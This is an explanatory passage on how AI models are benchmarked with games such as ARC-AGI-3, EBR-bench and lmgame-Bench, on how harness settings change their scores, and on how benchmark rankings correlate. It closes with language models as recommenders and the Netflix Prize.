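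Moufarek and Bolton also credit the games research with helping AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure prediction program, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. That connection is less direct, because AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already worked out and didn't use self-play. The games work may have contributed experience and confidence more than an algorithm.

Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* points out that reinforcement learning also plays a key role in training chatbots. OpenAI used the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the CoinRun agents, OpenAI Five and later ChatGPT. With PPO, a program tries something, receives a reward, and becomes slightly more likely to repeat whatever earned more than expected. CoinRun supplied the reward when the character reached the coin, but for ChatGPT, OpenAI had to train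 a separate network to predict which answers people would prefer.

The methods transferred most easily to problems that already resembled games. Software can count multiplications or check a proof as reliably as it can count points. A chatbot's answer to an open-ended request has no such score, so developers have to construct one, which is only a proxy for the answer's quality.

Playing strength is also weak evidence that a method will be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both surpassed the best human chess players, but Deep Blue's custom chess chips had little use outside chess. Researchers learned that AlphaZero's method was more widely useful only by trying it on other problems.

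### Can AI play a game it has never seen?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has long argued that the proper test is a wide range of unfamiliar games. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) he wrote that an AI able to play almost any video game, and to create many kinds of them, would be intelligent by any reasonable standard. He and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI is still far from this. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from the university's engineering school, goes through the three main approaches:

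- Reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of practice and overfits to the game it practises on.
- Planning programs, such as those for chess and Go, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide.
- Language models learn mostly from text, and when they do well at a familiar game, they often depend on a harness built for it, software that interprets the screen, manages memory and carries out actions.

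Popular Science quotes the paper's conclusion that for a language model facing an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure". It also reports that a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning program may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while a typical person works out even completely new mechanics in under 10 hours. Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether an AI can win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a person would need. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) had suggested a harder test, in which the rules change during play without warning.

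Later results support part of the argument. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026) tested three leading language models on Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. The models beat a random player every time, so they understood the rules. Against a good but imperfect search program, none of them won any of its ten games, and they lost after making only about ten moves each. With ten games per model, a true win rate of up to about 28% is still plausible, but the quick defeats suggest that the models play poorly. Connect Four is an old and familiar game, however, so novelty can't explain their trouble, and Togelius's explanation covers only part of the problem.

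Other evidence makes "almost certain failure" look too strong. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported that no major lab's model at first reached even 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar puzzle games. Later models have scored higher. SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2025 and built on its Gemini language model, can play some 3D games it didn't train on. Moufarek and Bolton describe its play as human-like in games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. But SIMA 2 follows a person's instructions using an ordinary keyboard and mouse, which is different from working out a game's aim and winning it alone. None of these results shows a model winning a hundred commercial games in the time a human would take.

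NYU Tandon's summary also concludes that an AI which can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. The paper's example of programming complicates this. Togelius and his colleagues say that AI has effectively mastered coding, which they compare to a game with clear rules and immediate feedback. In NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius discusses language models that can write a playable game from a single request but can't play one. Writing a game is valuable work, and some of it is open-ended, since someone has to decide what would be fun. A model that loses at Connect Four may therefore be good at other work, just as AlphaGo's victory didn't mean it could play checkers.

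## What happened when models faced unfamiliar games?

A program can become a Go champion after millions of practice games and still be slow to learn anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one player needs an hour to reach a certain standard at an unfamiliar game and another needs forty years, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though their scores end up equal. A system with general intelligence could learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

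Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, used puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle showed a few grids before and after some change, and the solver had to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle had its own rule, so memorised answers didn't help. But a developer can have a model generate, solve and check millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the results. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says it believes this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, which the prompt did not mention.

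### Counting moves in a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as objects, gravity and symmetry, and avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

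Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are fully private and are used in the foundation's annual competition. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

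The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For each level:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a is the agent's number. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20 / 40)², or 25%. Squaring makes inefficient play more costly, since the plain ratio would have been 50%. The cap of 1.15 limits the benefit of finding a trick that finishes a level in two moves. (The technical report gives the maximum level score as 115%, though squaring 1.15 would give 132%.)

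Later levels count for more. Here is an imaginary agent's result on a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The agent scores 2.25/15, or 15%, for completing three of the five levels. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

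Very different agents can therefore get similarly low scores. An agent that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 8%, while one that matched people on the first level of every five-level game but never completed the second would score about 7%.

### From under 1% to 7.8%

At the launch in March, the leading models scored almost nothing on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, but these models rarely completed even that about as efficiently as a human. The foundation later studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. It attributed their failures to recurring mistakes in reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic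 reasoning errors*.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, much higher than other models but far below the human baseline of 100%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, raised the question of whether the result would come to matter little once models had better memories or a better grasp of games with unknown rules.

Sol's score was hard to reconcile with its other achievements. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. It had also finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended.

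A much simpler program had scored a higher percentage than Sol on an early version of the benchmark, though the games were different, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The program won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those actions as it could to find a winning combination. It couldn't have proved a theorem, so a higher score on the benchmark was weak evidence of wider ability.

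### What the harness threw away

OpenAI looked for the cause in the official harness, the software around the model, and identified two problems with it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026).

First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, when the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids, while some levels take people around 50 actions.

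OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between actions and summarised the earlier part of the record when it became too long, instead of losing it. OpenAI calls this summarising compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and neither contains any advice about ARC-AGI-3.

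Sol's ability to build on its own earlier thinking was therefore most of what the July score missed. Long proofs depend on this ability, and the official harness largely blocked it. Memory probably doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so Sol was still below average with the better settings. A mathematical conjecture also comes with a precise statement of what to prove, whereas much of the work in these games is finding out what to aim for.

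Other developers changed far more than the model's memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a computer program. The harness checks the program's predictions against what has happened in the game so far, and the model revises the program when they are wrong. The model can then plan its moves inside the program without using up actions in the real game. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, scored 99%. When a game went badly, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and counted the higher score. The models were unchanged, so they already had most of the reasoning ability the games require but needed software to organise it.

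### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported the model's results on the semi-private games under two conditions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

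| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Under the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model set to low effort does some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

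Constantin (2026), in the Next Web article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times what Sol had scored about two months earlier. The article's headline therefore goes too far, because the new model accounts for most of the gain and the change of harness for the last 37 points.

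Astra was also efficient by the benchmark's own measure, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the adapter and maximum effort. Once a model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even in games it eventually solved. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game in its notes, which may explain how it played so efficiently. For instance, it recorded that it should extend one coloured mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2.

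This efficiency measure counts only moves. The foundation's definition of intelligence could also cover time, computing power or money, but the foundation chose moves as a stand-in for all of them. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but it cost far more. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

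### Which score should count?

The foundation had argued since the launch that its official scores should come from models without special help. In its view, a future general intelligence won't need a person to prepare it for each new task, and scores achieved with a clever harness reflect the skill of whoever built it. It had some evidence from harnesses that it hired researchers to build around three public games and then tried on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

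OpenAI replied, in effect, that no harness is neutral, because a test always measures a model together with choices about its memory and prompts. A generic harness can remove something the model was trained to rely on, so OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that customers use.

The foundation's argument is strong against a harness that contains strategies for ARC-AGI-3, but much weaker against retained reasoning, which helps with almost any long task. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harness research into their models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. The human baseline also supports OpenAI's side, because the people who set it could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

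The standard harness still separates the best models, while the adapter scores are close to the maximum. The foundation now publishes both, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores it released on 4 December. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with the adapter, and it scored 70.3% without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. The gap between the two models was about 20 points under the standard harness but only 2.5 points with the adapters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%.

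The adapter score is probably more useful to someone choosing a system, since it is closer to the performance they would get. The standard score compares models from different companies under identical conditions, but it partly measures how well each model performs after losing its private reasoning.

The foundation's competition, held on the data science site Kaggle, had stricter conditions. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and doesn't allow internet access during the test, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. A team called Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but no one won the $700,000 prize for a perfect score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which had scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard by December using a freely available model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The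 agent tries a few actions at a time to test its guesses about a game's rules. It saves the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files so it doesn't have to work them out again.

### What a perfect score leaves open

In April, the ARC Prize Foundation described ARC-AGI-3 as the only benchmark of its kind that top systems had not saturated. Less than five months later, Astra scored 99.9%. The foundation called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but repeated its launch statement that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It explained that the games have a narrow format, with closed-ended goals and rules that always work the same way, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

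The goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game is hidden from the player at first, but it isn't open-ended, because the game's software detects a win as reliably as a chess program detects checkmate. In Herbert Simon's terms, the game has a definite test of success that the player has to discover, whereas the architect of an original house starts without one. ARC-AGI-3 did show that models can explore, form hypotheses and correct them, which open-ended work also requires. Models can do this and still fall short at the work itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that a research group expects of its employees. The foundation plans to focus its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, on inventing new ideas.

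The results count against the prediction by Julian Togelius and his colleagues that a language model would almost certainly fail at an unseen game. But the test they proposed was harder, because it would use commercial games, which are much longer and more varied than these puzzles. The median attempt by ARC-AGI-3's human testers lasted 7.4 minutes.

### Does practice help?

People learn most jobs over weeks, by repeating tasks and noticing what went wrong. Epoch AI, the research group behind the employee test, built EBR-bench to find out whether models can improve in this way. The models play Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, many times in a row. Epoch chose the game because few people have written about it, so models probably haven't memorised good strategies, and because it consists almost entirely of cards with text. An experienced person needs two to four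 hours to play through the section Epoch uses, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. The models had the rulebook and a card database, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their 10 or 30 playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert human's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Someone looking only at the final scores would have seen steady progress on a test of learning, although Epoch found no evidence that learning had improved.

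In this game, harm from animals and obstacles ("fatigue") removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not learn to limit fatigue as well as an expert does. Each lost 2.1 cards per round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day. An expert loses about 0.6 and can play about 15 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and lasts about 5. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst and the practice games were free. Even with a strategy guide from Epoch, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

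The harness also affected these results. A model has to summarise its record of the game when the record gets too long, and Epoch found that the timing of the summaries could change a score by up to three objectives. GPT-5.5 did 13.3 percentage points better when it summarised early, while Fable 5 did 11.9 points worse, so no single setting was fair to both. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game but concluded that the set-up might be understating the models' ability to learn. It also found that the models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in place, and it suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill it wants to measure.

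### One overpowered card

When GPT-6 Astra took the test in September, it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. According to Epoch AI, it did so by exploiting one overpowered card that let a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. Epoch banned the card on 22 September.

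Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defends the ban but acknowledges that the strategy was legitimate and that the best human tester had used it too. Finding the strongest legal strategy is good play in an ordinary game, and Astra had noticed something that other models had missed. But Epoch wanted to measure how well a model learns a complicated activity with many parts, and a perfect score had come to depend largely on spotting "one weird trick". Because changing the rules after a model does well can look unfair, Epoch retested several other leading models without the card and found no significant change in their scores.

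Epoch had also adopted a more direct measure of learning, which compares a model's best result in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best result when it gets only two playthroughs in total. The learning score is the difference between them, so a model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it scores 3. In July, these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three.

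In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names the first three models whose play got much better over ten playthroughs: Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. For the human comparison, Epoch paid 13 people to learn the game for up to 60 hours each, then measured their improvement by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may overstate human learning because the players knew the early games wouldn't count, although Epoch saw nobody treat them as throwaways.

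Playing this game is closer to learning on the job than ARC-AGI-3 is, because the model has to decide over many hours what to remember. But the evidence comes from one game with a fixed list of objectives, and the models learn only by keeping notes and summaries. It does not show whether they would improve as much at a job where nobody counts objectives.

Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a better-known commercial card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting up through a tower. On SpireClimb, a benchmark based on the game and its sequel, Epoch AI found that leading models went within months from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. They win at most 20% at the hardest setting, so the benchmark can still distinguish between strong models.

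## Do game and recommendation scores agree with other benchmarks?

A benchmark such as SpireClimb can separate strong models from weak ones without showing why the strong ones do better. Researchers can learn more by checking a game's convergent validity, which is its agreement with other tests of the same ability. If the models that are best at a puzzle game are also best at maths and programming, the game may measure a kind of reasoning that all three need.

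### Six games and twenty other benchmarks

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, tested 13 language models on six well-known games. They then took eight of the models and compared their rankings on the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks:

| Game | What the player does | Benchmarks with similar rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck | Maths and coding |
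| Tetris | Fits falling blocks into complete rows | Pattern-finding puzzles |
| 2048 | Slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones | Pattern-finding puzzles |
| Candy Crush | Swaps sweets to line up matching ones | Coding |
| Ace Attorney | Questions witnesses and presents evidence in court | Language |
| Super Mario Bros | Runs and jumps through a level | Left out because scores varied too much between runs |

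In the 2025 preprint of *lmgame-Bench*, the games separated the models poorly without a harness, with 40% of runs scoring no better than random play. The harness describes the screen in text, such as "Box at (2,3)", and stores recent moves and advice about past mistakes. With it, nearly 87% of runs beat random play, and OpenAI's o3 came first or tied for first in five of the six games. But o3 also wrote the advice for the other models and described some of the images, so their scores partly reflect its help.

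Hu and colleagues also tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' ranks in language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The predictions correlated at 0.93 with the real ranking for Sokoban but at only 0.25 for 2048. Even the close fit for Sokoban is weak evidence, because the formula had six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. The results also depended on the choice of subjects. At first, Tetris seemed to depend most on coding and maths. When the researchers replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, it seemed to depend almost entirely on puzzles, and the weight on maths fell from 1.98 to zero.

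### What eight models can show

For eight models without ties, the rank correlation between two tests is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of d²) / 84

Here d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose six of the models are two places apart and the other two are one place apart. The squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 0.69. With eight models, that falls short of the roughly 0.74 needed to reach the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a correlation strong enough to reach that level less than one time in 20. Hu and colleagues compared five games with 20 benchmarks. Even if the games had nothing in common with the benchmarks, about five of those 100 correlations would reach the 5% level by chance.

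A correlation can pass this test and still not reflect a shared skill. Five of the eight models were reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. On Sokoban with the harness, the five reasoning models scored between 2.3 and 8, and the other three scored 0. If two benchmarks both put all five reasoning models above the other three but order the models within each group at random, their correlation will still average 0.71.

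Release dates have a similar effect. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so even unrelated tests may correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it tracks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch warns that some pairs of benchmarks share only a few models, and that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher.

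Small samples can also hide a real connection. Hu and colleagues found that models that could reproduce more of Ace Attorney's script scored higher on the game, with a correlation of 0.87 among six models. They then replaced the characters' names, reworded the text and told the models to reason about the evidence. The correlation fell to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant, so they concluded that it had disappeared. But with six models even a correlation of 0.8 isn't significant, so memory of the script may still have helped.

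### Training a model on Sokoban

Improving a model at one task and then testing it on another gives better evidence of a shared skill than comparing rankings does. Hu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on Sokoban with a single box and another on Tetris with a 4 × 4 board. Both copies had to write out their reasoning before each move.

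They tested the copies on the two games and on several other tasks. In Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in WebShop it looks for a product in a simulated online shop. They also used GSM8K's school maths problems and BIRD, which asks for database queries. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Original model | Original model, no written reasoning | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
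|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (6 × 6) | 11.3 | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris (one block type) | 9.0 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (shown as a grid) | 9.0 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 37.9 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | – | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | – | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban seems to have nearly tripled the model's WebShop score, from 7.0% to 19.1%. But the original model scored 37.9% when it didn't have to write out its reasoning, so much of the gain may have come from learning the required format. In their conference slides, *Lmgame Bench*, Hu and colleagues ask whether the model learned only the format, and point to Blocksworld as evidence that it learned more. The model trained on Sokoban scored 29.5% on Blocksworld, well above the original model in either format, so some planning skill does seem to have transferred.

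The training did not improve the maths score (GSM8K), which had little room to rise, and the database query score (BIRD) fell. Training on GSM8K alone also did little for Sokoban or Blocksworld. Training on an equal mix of Sokoban and GSM8K improved both, though each improved less than when it was trained alone. Yet across the eight models, Sokoban rankings correlated strongly with maths and coding rankings. One likely reason is that developers improve their models at all of these tasks together. The experiment used one small model and only 200 training steps, so larger models might transfer more.

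### One factor behind most scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a large table of scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first such sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation, and all its main weights were positive and similar in size. BALROG, a collection of games, had a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Models that score higher on BALROG therefore tend to score higher on the other benchmarks too.

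The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts this common factor on a scale. It uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. On a second benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 170, the model at 160 should score 27%. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and steepness together from the available results, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks.

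Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. The spacing of the points depends on the formula, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not equal one from 85 to 100.

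The common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent", and both would produce much the same table of scores. In the deep case, a single ability underlies all the tests, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Epoch's evidence slightly supports the contingent explanation. The second component, which was only borderline significant, favoured office and computer tasks over vision and advanced maths, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. A benchmark based on Factorio, a game about building factories, was grouped with the office tasks on this component. The Sokoban experiment also fits the contingent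 explanation, because getting better at the game did not improve performance in maths.

### Chess puzzles as a test of reasoning

A language model may have to use general reasoning to find a good chess move, unlike a chess engine such as Stockfish. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A program created them by playing games with random openings and picking positions where a player had missed the best move. The positions don't appear anywhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

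Epoch thinks chess has little wider significance but that the puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning. Some support comes from *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models scored on them. All three of its grouping methods put the chess puzzles with tests of programming, command-line work and professional tasks. The author guesses that all of these need reasoning over several steps.

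The author also stresses that the data are noisy, since many pairs of benchmarks share only a few models. A game about guessing where a photo was taken was grouped with science questions and competition maths, which may be a coincidence. Among people, scores on Epoch's puzzles didn't closely follow chess ratings. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75% of their puzzles, while one rated 2265 solved 50%. But only five people took part, and each tried only about 20 puzzles.

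### GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains

Game scores and general indices don't always rise together when a new model appears, which suggests that they measure different things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness, but gained much less on the ECI. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, also found a modest gain on its Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a modest gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer.

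| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Intelligence Index, 3 September | 61 | 61 |
| Intelligence Index, 9 September | 47 | 53 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Four ECI points equal about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the jump on ARC-AGI-3, because percentages and index points are different units. Under the ECI formula, a model's score on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.75 could rise from 8% to 63% when the model's capability increases by four points.

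That explanation can't account for scores that fell. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. That gap implies Astra would be preferred to Sol about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. But Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on another test of office work, with projects that span several weeks. Lee also found uneven results on technical subjects. Astra set a record of 170 on the ECI for maths but scored 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

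The size of the general gain also depended on which tests the index included. Willison (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis scored both Astra and Sol at 61 on launch day. Within a week, Artificial Analysis had revised the index, and Astra led Sol by six points.

### Language models as recommenders

To use a language model as a recommender, researchers can describe what a person has chosen before and ask whether the person would click on a new item. The model gives the possible answers "yes" and "no" a numerical score each, and the researchers convert the two scores into a probability:

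click probability = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.73. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on this task and on predicting the next item a person would choose. Using data on fashion, news, videos, books and music, they compared the models with conventional recommenders, which are much smaller programs trained on user logs.

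Liu and colleagues review earlier studies in which language models that had not been trained on logs of users' choices beat random recommendations but lost to conventional recommenders. A language model may be able to describe what two books are about, but the logs record whether readers of one also chose the other. When Liu and colleagues trained language models on the logs, the best ones overtook the conventional recommenders. They scored up to 5% higher on AUC, the chance that a recommender ranks an item the person clicked above one they didn't. On next-item prediction, their NDCG, which measures how near the top the correct item is ranked, was up to 170% higher, though mainly in comparison with a single conventional design.

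The language models were too slow for live recommendation. A conventional recommender ran much faster and achieved up to 95% of their performance when it was given numerical summaries of the items' text that a language model had produced in advance.

It is less clear whether generally stronger models recommend better. The general-purpose models in the study included GPT-3.5 and Llama, which were already behind the best chatbots of early 2025. Differences in how recommenders are designed can also hide differences in model ability. *Augment or Not* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) compared recommenders that use only a language model with ones that add other techniques, and found that design choices affected how well they worked. A fair test would adapt a range of current models in the same way, then compare their rankings on recommendation and general benchmarks.

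Recommendation accuracy is a poor sign of general ability. A small program that can only recommend, but has access to user logs, can recommend more accurately than a language model that also writes essays and code. Accuracy might be more informative for new items, which have no logs yet, so a recommender has to rely on their descriptions. Liu and colleagues note that language models have done better than conventional recommenders in some of these cases.

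## Does offline recommendation accuracy predict what users do?

Recommendation accuracy may be a good sign of how well a system recommends, even if it is a poor sign of general ability. Researchers mostly measure it offline, but companies want to know what users will do when they see new recommendations.

### The Netflix Prize

When Netflix began its million-dollar contest in October 2006, it still rented out DVDs by post. It released about 100 million star ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and withheld another 2.8 million for scoring. Contestants could see their score on half of the withheld ratings, and the judges used the other half to choose the winner. Nobody outside Netflix knew which ratings were in which half, so it was hard to tune a program to the final test.

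Predicting each film's average rating gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 1.05, compared with 0.9525 for Netflix's own program, Cinematch. One team beat Cinematch within a week, but reaching the 10% improvement required for the prize took almost three years. In 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won with an RMSE of 0.8567. A rival team, The Ensemble, matched that result but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

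The winning entry blended hundreds of models. One of the most useful types was matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each customer and each film. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If a customer's numbers are 0.8 and −0.5 and a film's are 1.0 and 0.4, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the program might predict a rating 0.6 stars above average. The numbers have no preset meaning, though one of them may turn out to reflect something like the amount of action in a film.

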